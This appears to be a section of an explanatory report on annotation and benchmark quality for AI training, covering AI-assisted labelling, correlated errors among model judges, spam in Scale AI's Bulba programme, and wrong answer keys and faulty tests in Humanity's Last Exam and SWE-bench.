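Another precaution is to show the model's answer only after a person has given theirs. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled text in several languages, did this to keep the first judgement independent, and the model's output still revealed labels that people had missed. In the ibuprofen item, a reviewer would choose between the answers before seeing that the model had found the drug interaction. Liu and colleagues, the Skywork team, did the opposite for questions with objective answers and had a model mark each response correct or incorrect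 before the annotator saw it. The team reports that this made annotation much faster, but it also exposes annotators to the model's mistakes.

### The review of AI labels in FLUID

To test AI assistants, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FLUID*, labelled videos of one person coaching another through tasks such as making coffee. For the first dataset, four models independently labelled each action and marked when it began and ended. Human reviewers then checked the labels that at least two models agreed on and watched the whole video for missed actions.

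| Outcome | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 665 | 25% |
| Kept after editing | 1,423 | 55% |
| Rejected | 523 | 20% |

A second model's support was not enough to make a proposal safe to accept. The reviewers had also co-written the paper, so they had more reason to be careful than a contractor paid by the item. But an edit could be a small change of timing, so the counts do not mean that 75% of the proposals were seriously wrong. When models proposed moments for a coach to make a useful remark, reviewers moved 56–79% of them, typically by one to three seconds. The counts also do not show how many wrong proposals the reviewers accepted.

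The team then improved its process and applied it to a second dataset, where people checked only 399 remarks, just under 10%. They checked these after the team had finalized the labels for the experiments. The audit measured the quality of the labels but did not improve them, because the team left the corrections out so that every AI assistant faced the same test.

### When the drafting model also grades

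A model that grades its own work is likely to approve its own mistakes. Suppose a model leaves the kidney warning out of an answer about ibuprofen because it misses an interaction with another drug. If the same model writes the grading list, it will probably omit the warning from that too, and the answer will pass. If the vendor then trains the model on those grades, the training will reinforce the omission.

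Kim and colleagues measured how shared errors distort grading by using models' own answers to mark other models on multiple-choice questions. When a judge and another model chose the same wrong option, the judge marked it correct. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

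Suppose one model drafts 1,000 preference labels and another checks them. Each is wrong on 20% of items, and a human arbiter who is right 85% of the time settles their disagreements. The result depends on the correlation between the models' errors:

| Correlation | Items both get wrong | Disagreements | Labels still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 320 | 8.8% |
| 0.25 | 80 | 240 | 11.6% |
| 0.7 | 152 | 96 | 16.6% |
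| 0.95 | 192 | 16 | 19.4% |

When the correlation between the models' errors is 0.95, the extra tier lowers the error rate only from 20% to 19.4%. The models also agree on 98.4% of items, compared with 68% when their errors are independent, so the vendor's records look best when the extra tier removes very few errors.

The high correlations in the table are realistic for similar models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated correlations of 0.94–0.97 for panels of Qwen3 judges and 0.66–0.71 for panels of MiniMax judges. Judges in larger mixed panels are also correlated, but less strongly. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

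A second model from another company may still make the same mistakes as the first. Hossain and colleagues found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that both kinds made mistakes on the same items, even with each vendor's more advanced models. Looking for contradictions doesn't solve this either because, as Gorbett and colleagues point out, shared and consistent errors don't produce any.

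In FLUID, these roles overlapped. The model Qwen3.8-27B decided 91% of the second dataset's labels for whether a coach's remark was necessary, then judged whether each AI assistant's remarks matched the coach's. The team's own assistant ran on another Qwen model, which had helped propose labels. The overlap doesn't prove that the scores are biased, and deciding whether a remark is necessary is a different task from comparing two remarks. Having people grade a random sample of the assistants' remarks would show whether the scores are biased.

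A vendor can test its own combination of labeller and checker before relying on it. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025) provides a suitable design. GPT, Claude and Gemini each labelled what tutors said to students, then checked their own labels and one another's, and the researchers compared the results with human labels. The software recorded the first label, the checker's decision, the final label and the reason, which is enough to measure each checker's rates.

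### What checking every item is worth

Even a poor AI reviewer can help people catch more errors in limited review time. Suppose people can review 100 of the 1,000 items in the running example, where 200 are wrong. If they choose the 100 at random, 19.0% of the batch is still wrong after review, as calculated earlier.

Suppose a model first checks all 1,000 items and flags 25% of the wrong ones and 4% of the correct ones, like the weak judges in *Beyond Consensus*. It flags 82 items, of which 50 are wrong. If people review these and 18 others chosen at random, 16.9% of the batch will still be wrong. The 100 reviews remove about three times as many errors as they would without the model's flags.

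Shared errors erase most of that gain. If the model drafted the labels itself and its checking errors have a 0.95 correlation with its drafting errors, it will flag only 16 items, eight of them wrong. Reviewing those and 84 others chosen at random leaves 18.7% of the batch wrong, barely better than using no AI reviewer.

When a model checks every item, a mistake in its instructions can also affect every item. A human reviewer who mistakes necessary drug warnings for padding spoils only the items they handle, while a model that makes the same mistake can spoil the whole batch. This is a good reason to let the model flag items but not change them until the vendor has measured how often it introduces errors.

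The vendor should also have people review some of the items the model has approved. In the example with 82 flags, the other 918 items contain 150 errors, and accepting those items automatically would let all 150 through. A blind check of a random sample will show which errors the model misses, and the vendor should repeat the check whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the guidelines.

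## Documented failures, traced tier by tier

Outsiders can trace an error from the person who made it to the person who found it only if someone leaks a vendor's records or publishes a dataset with its answers. Leaked documents give a partial view of spam in Scale AI's work for Google. Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified, two public benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models), give a fuller view of how errors get through. Experts reviewed every item in both before release, but later checks still found many faults.

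### Spam in Scale AI's Bulba programme

Scale AI's Bulba Experts programme, which trained Google's AI systems, was supposed to employ experts in the relevant fields. The magazine Inc. obtained internal documents covering 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents define spam in the programme as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes", according to Landymore in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

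Reviewers need to know the subject to spot false information, whereas anyone can recognise gibberish in seconds. AI-written reasoning isn't the expert thinking the client was paying for, even when it is correct.

Recruitment should have stopped much of this before any reviewer saw it. A former queue manager at Remotasks, a platform that Scale owns, told Inc. that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them or ran background checks. A former contributor said that Scale "just hired everybody who could breathe".

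Queue managers, the next tier, reviewed and approved the work. The same manager said the team assigning contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the queue, where they spammed every task, and that there were too few people to track them down. Many spammers still got paid, and some who got caught came back by using a VPN, which disguises a computer's location.

An invented example shows how quickly spam can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose 200 honest writers each submit 10 items a day, and the reviewers can read 600 of the 2,000, or 30%. Then 800 spammers join and submit 40 items each, since gibberish takes little time to write. The reviewers can now read only 1.8% of the 34,000 items submitted each day. Even if they recognise all the spam they open, more than 98% of it goes through unreviewed.

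Checking each new person first would have worked better. Reading one item from each of the 800 newcomers would take the team one and a third days, and the software could lock each new account until a reviewer had passed its first item. Argonaut's reviewers went further and checked everything new writers produced for four weeks.

Scale's countermeasures were cruder. In memos and guidelines, Scale called for refusing or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. A country ban also shuts out honest writers, and spammers can get around it with a VPN or a rented account. Scale also advised supervisors to run entries through ZeroGPT, an AI detector, which doesn't detect false information that a person typed.

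Some contractors were penalised by mistake. In 2025, Business Insider found 85 of Scale's working documents that anyone with the link could view. Ticong (2025) reports in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that they included spreadsheets labelling contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and the names of people "mistakenly banned". Anyone with the link could also edit some of these files, so they are a poor record of who had cheated. In response, Scale disabled public sharing and opened an investigation.

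Scale's spokesperson told Inc. that its story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything. Such safeguards don't contradict the contractors' account, because a vendor can pay a spammer and still delete the spam before delivery.

How much spam reached Google depends on how much was submitted as well as on how good the safeguards were. Suppose a final filter rejects 95% of spam and 5% of honest work. If half of the submissions are spam, 5% of the work that passes will be spam, but if 90% are spam, the share rises to 32%. Only a blind audit of delivered batches could show how much got through, and neither Scale nor Google has published one.

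The behaviour of Scale's clients is weak evidence about quality. Ticong cites a Reuters report that Google and Microsoft were backing away from Scale, though neither company had confirmed it. But Meta, a Google competitor, had just bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion, which gave Google an obvious reason not to share its training plans with Scale. OpenAI had been reducing its work with Scale for months, though Ticong gives no reason.

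### How Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions

Scale AI also helped build a benchmark whose contributors mostly had the qualifications that Bulba's contributors often lacked. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 people, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, supplied the benchmark's 2,500 questions. Each question came with a written solution and an *answer key*, the answer that graders treat as correct.

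The organisers wanted questions that the best models of the time couldn't answer, so the software tested each question on several models before any reviewer saw it and rejected it if they answered correctly. The writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these and suggested improvements, and each question received one to three reviews. In a second round, organisers and expert reviewers approved the best. The review process yielded 6,000 candidates and finally the 2,500 public questions.

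Writers had strong reasons to get a question past the models. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

The filter keeps questions that the models fail, whether because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong. Suppose writers submit 10,000 questions and 5% of the keys are wrong. The models correctly answer 80% of the 9,500 questions with correct keys, so the filter keeps the other 1,900. It also keeps 490 of the 500 questions with wrong keys, because the models make the same mistake as the writer on only 2% of them. The filter therefore passes 2,390 questions, of which 20.5% have wrong keys.

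In general, if *e* is the share of submitted keys that are wrong, *a* the share of sound questions that the models answer, and *b* the share of wrongly keyed questions that defeat them, then:

share of kept questions with wrong keys = eb / [eb + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

Better models make the problem worse, because they remove more of the sound questions and almost none of the faulty ones. With the other numbers unchanged:

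| Sound questions that the models answer | Kept questions with wrong keys |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

The real filter passed about 19% of attempts. If it passed 98% of attempts with wrong keys, each percentage point of wrong keys among the attempts became about five points among the questions that reached reviewers. This estimate is rough because writers could change a question and try again, so the 70,000 attempts were not 70,000 different questions. Retrying also carries a risk, because a writer can defeat the models by making a question ambiguous.

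The rule for multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam, selected for wrong answer keys even more directly. A question passed if the models on average did worse than random guessing. Models that know nothing about a subject should do about as well as guessing, but models that know the right answer will do much worse if the key names a different option.

The expert reviewers should have caught the wrong answer keys, but their instructions did not require them to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. They could also see the writer's answer and solution, as in the primed checks that hospitals use.

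Suppose the reviewers reject 2% of sound questions. If they catch 60% of the wrong keys, 9.5% of the questions they pass will still have wrong keys. If the five-minute limit reduces the catch rate to 20%, 17% will. About one-sixth of the exam's keys would then have been wrong, even if the contributors were 95% accurate and the reviewers were reasonably careful for the time they had.

### Checking the exam's answers again

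FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed strange questions in Humanity's Last Exam while testing its agents on it. In July 2025, it reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* explains that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis.

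One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of this artificial element. Chemists expect it to be a solid, and some argue that it is too reactive to count as noble.

Another question asked how long a pharmacist may keep a single-dose ampule after opening it in a sterile environment. The answer key gave one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the American standard as allowing an hour for vials but requiring immediate use of ampules. FutureHouse also found a slide presentation that could easily mislead readers, and suspected that the key's answer came from it. A reviewer who looked up the answer might have found the same slides and approved the key.

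The organisers responded with their own check, reported in a revised version of their preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The organisers considered this rule close to FutureHouse's method, and noted that experts often disagree on complex health topics.

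Much of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore comes from the counting rule. The rest could be due to chance or to differences between the two sets of questions. An expert's disagreement also doesn't prove that a key is wrong. If a single expert disputes 80% of wrong keys and 10% of correct ones, the correction for auditors' mistakes turns a 25% disagreement rate into an estimated error rate of 21%. Some disputes may be differences of opinion, but the exam's rules called for questions with unambiguous answers.

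In February 2026, a team at Alibaba published *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a check of the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. The team's own experts then made the final decision, confirming 668 of the 2,500 questions as released. For questions that seemed repairable, two separate groups of experts proposed corrections and an adjudicator chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The team could not settle the remaining 689.

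Not all of the other 1,832 questions had wrong answer keys. Some had a faulty solution, which scoring ignores, and others had only formatting errors. The team also confirmed a question only when it had positive evidence that the question was sound. In physics, engineering and the humanities, most of the unconfirmed answers were uncertain, not proven wrong.

The models' scores give a better idea of how many faults mattered. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the text-only questions where the team had changed the question or the answer key, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on all text-only questions. If the changes caused the whole rise, the changed questions make up about 26% of the text-only set (9.95 points divided by 38.04). The same calculation for the six other models listed gives between 24% and 29%.

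These gains don't prove that every correction was right. Changing an answer key to match the models' usual answer raises their scores even if the original key was correct, and models helped to find the faults and suggest repairs. Alibaba also makes some of the models that the exam ranks. The experts made the final decisions, which reduces the risk, but measuring that risk would require another blind check of the revised questions.

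Models' confidence can also help identify bad answer keys. On the changed questions, the typical gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 points to 28 after the corrections. A vendor could look for items on which several strong models confidently reject the key. Because models share many errors, the vendor should send those items to an expert and not change the key until the expert has decided.

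### Why three reviews did not fix SWE-bench

SWE-bench measures how well AI models fix software, using real reports of bugs and missing features from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code and writes a change. The benchmark then runs tests that the model cannot see, which the project's developers wrote for their own fix. The developers wrote these tests to check one particular change they had discussed among themselves, not to define every acceptable solution.

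The benchmark therefore began with a high error rate. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers experienced in Python screened 1,699 of the benchmark's problems. Each developer first had to pass a trial based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three people then separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 from any one of them removed the problem.

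This removed 68.3% of the problems, including those with other serious faults that the developers reported. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining problems as SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies widely adopted. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 33.2% of the new set when run with the best available supporting software, compared with 16% of the original.

By early 2026, the best score had reached 80.9% and progress had slowed, so OpenAI looked at what models were still failing. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. A further team rechecked every fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

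| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

One problem asked for a diagram tool to read the type hints in Python code. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so any solution that used another name failed at once. Another problem came from a change that fixed three separate bugs in a mathematical function. The tests covered all three bugs, but the description covered only one.

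The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model kept failing. As with Humanity's Last Exam, that selection concentrates the faults. The 82 faulty problems among the 138 audited make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. A model that fails all 82 can score at most 83.6%, so a leading score of 80.9% left very little room for improvement.

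The 2024 screening may nevertheless have caught most of the faulty problems. It removed about 1,160 of the 1,699 problems and left about 539. If 16.4% of those were faulty, 88 faulty problems survived. The three developers together would then have missed only about 7% of the faulty problems if every removal was justified, or 13% if only half were. OpenAI thought the screening probably removed too many problems. Even a combined catch rate of around 90% leaves many errors when well over a third of the incoming items are faulty.

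The faults that survived screening were also the hardest to see. A developer who reads a problem description alongside the accepted fix and its tests sees that all three agree. To notice that the tests are too strict, the developer has to think of a different correct solution. The screeners were not necessarily experts in the projects' code, which would have made this harder. A fourth developer with the same materials would probably have missed many of the same faults.

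By 2026, the auditors could draw on many serious attempts by a capable model, which the first reviewers had largely lacked. If the tests reject a working solution that a model has written, nobody has to imagine a correct solution that the tests would fail.

The faults also gave some models an advantage over others. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so each had been trained on those problems. A model trained on the fix can supply a function name that the description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly request. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced this setting.

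OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated the flagged problems, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Engineers also reviewed the 286 problems, five to each, and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

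OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. But neither group reviewed the 445 problems that the software had passed. If 5% of those are also broken, the engineers' figure rises from 34% to 37%. A random sample of the 445 would have shown whether the software missed many broken problems.

The agents were least reliable on tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Such tests raise scores and overly strict ones lower them, so a plausible overall score can hide many errors of both kinds.

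### What carries over to training data

Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified are test sets, so their faults distort the scores of finished models. The same faults in training data change how a model behaves, which also happens if a company trains on these test sets.

AI companies train models on questions with answer keys and on programming problems with tests, and reward the attempts that pass. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 10% of the time, and the key lists that wrong answer as correct. Under the formula for reinforcement learning used earlier, with a reward of 1 for matching the key, 0 for anything else and an optimisation strength of 3, the wrong answer's share rises to 69%. If the model never gives the wrong answer, every attempt gets the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. Wrong keys are most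 dangerous when they match a mistake the model already makes sometimes.

Programming tests cause similar problems. A test that requires a function name the task never stated rewards memory and guesswork. Unfinished work can pass when tests check too little, just as an incomplete answer about ibuprofen can score well when the grading list omits the kidney warning.

The same selection effect occurs whenever a company trains on items its current model gets wrong. This sensibly avoids wasting effort on easy items, but it also selects for wrong labels. Suppose 5% of preference labels are wrong, and a reward model disputes 20% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones. About 17% of the disputed labels are then wrong. Training only on those labels would more than triple the error rate, even though no one had made a new mistake.

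Because the filter concentrates errors, the thorough check should come after it. In the example of 10,000 exam questions, the filter leaves 2,390 questions that contain 490 of the 500 wrong keys. A random sample of 2,390 submissions would contain only about 120. The budget for the check should reflect the error rate after filtering, which is four times the rate among submissions.

A reviewer should also answer each kept question before seeing the answer key. For a programming problem, the reviewer can write a solution from the description alone and then run the tests on it. This takes far more than five minutes. A company that can't do this for 13,000 questions can do it for a random few hundred and use the result to decide whether to keep the rest.

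### Comparing the cases

| | Bulba | Humanity's Last Exam | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| What entered | Gibberish, false information and AI-written reasoning | Wrong or disputed answer keys | Tests that reject correct code, and vague descriptions |
| Who should have caught it | Recruiters, then queue managers | Expert reviewers | Three developers per problem |
| Why it passed | Nobody verified degrees, and there were too few reviewers | The difficulty filter concentrated wrong keys, and reviewers could skip long checks | Reviewers had to imagine other valid solutions |
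| Who found it | Scale's own staff and contractors, then Inc. | FutureHouse, then the organisers and Zhai and colleagues | OpenAI, by studying a model's failures |
| What changed | Country bans and an AI detector | A vetted subset, a revised preprint and a corrected edition | OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
| Known extent | No figure for delivered work | Experts disputed 18–29% of answers in the chemistry and biology checks | At least 16% of problems |

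These cases are a biased sample of annotation work. FutureHouse investigated because the questions looked odd, and OpenAI because progress had slowed. News outlets don't report on batches that pass their audits. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to the error rate of an ordinary batch of training data.

The sample also leaves out failures that nobody noticed or was willing to reveal. Training data is usually private, so outsiders can't check it as they can a public benchmark. Leaks revealed the dismissals on OpenAI projects, and OpenAI chose to publish the study that found errors in ChatGPT data rated "flawless". Nobody complains about a mistake that the writers, reviewers and auditors all share, and a spammer who clicks at random leaves no nonsensical text that a journalist could quote as evidence.
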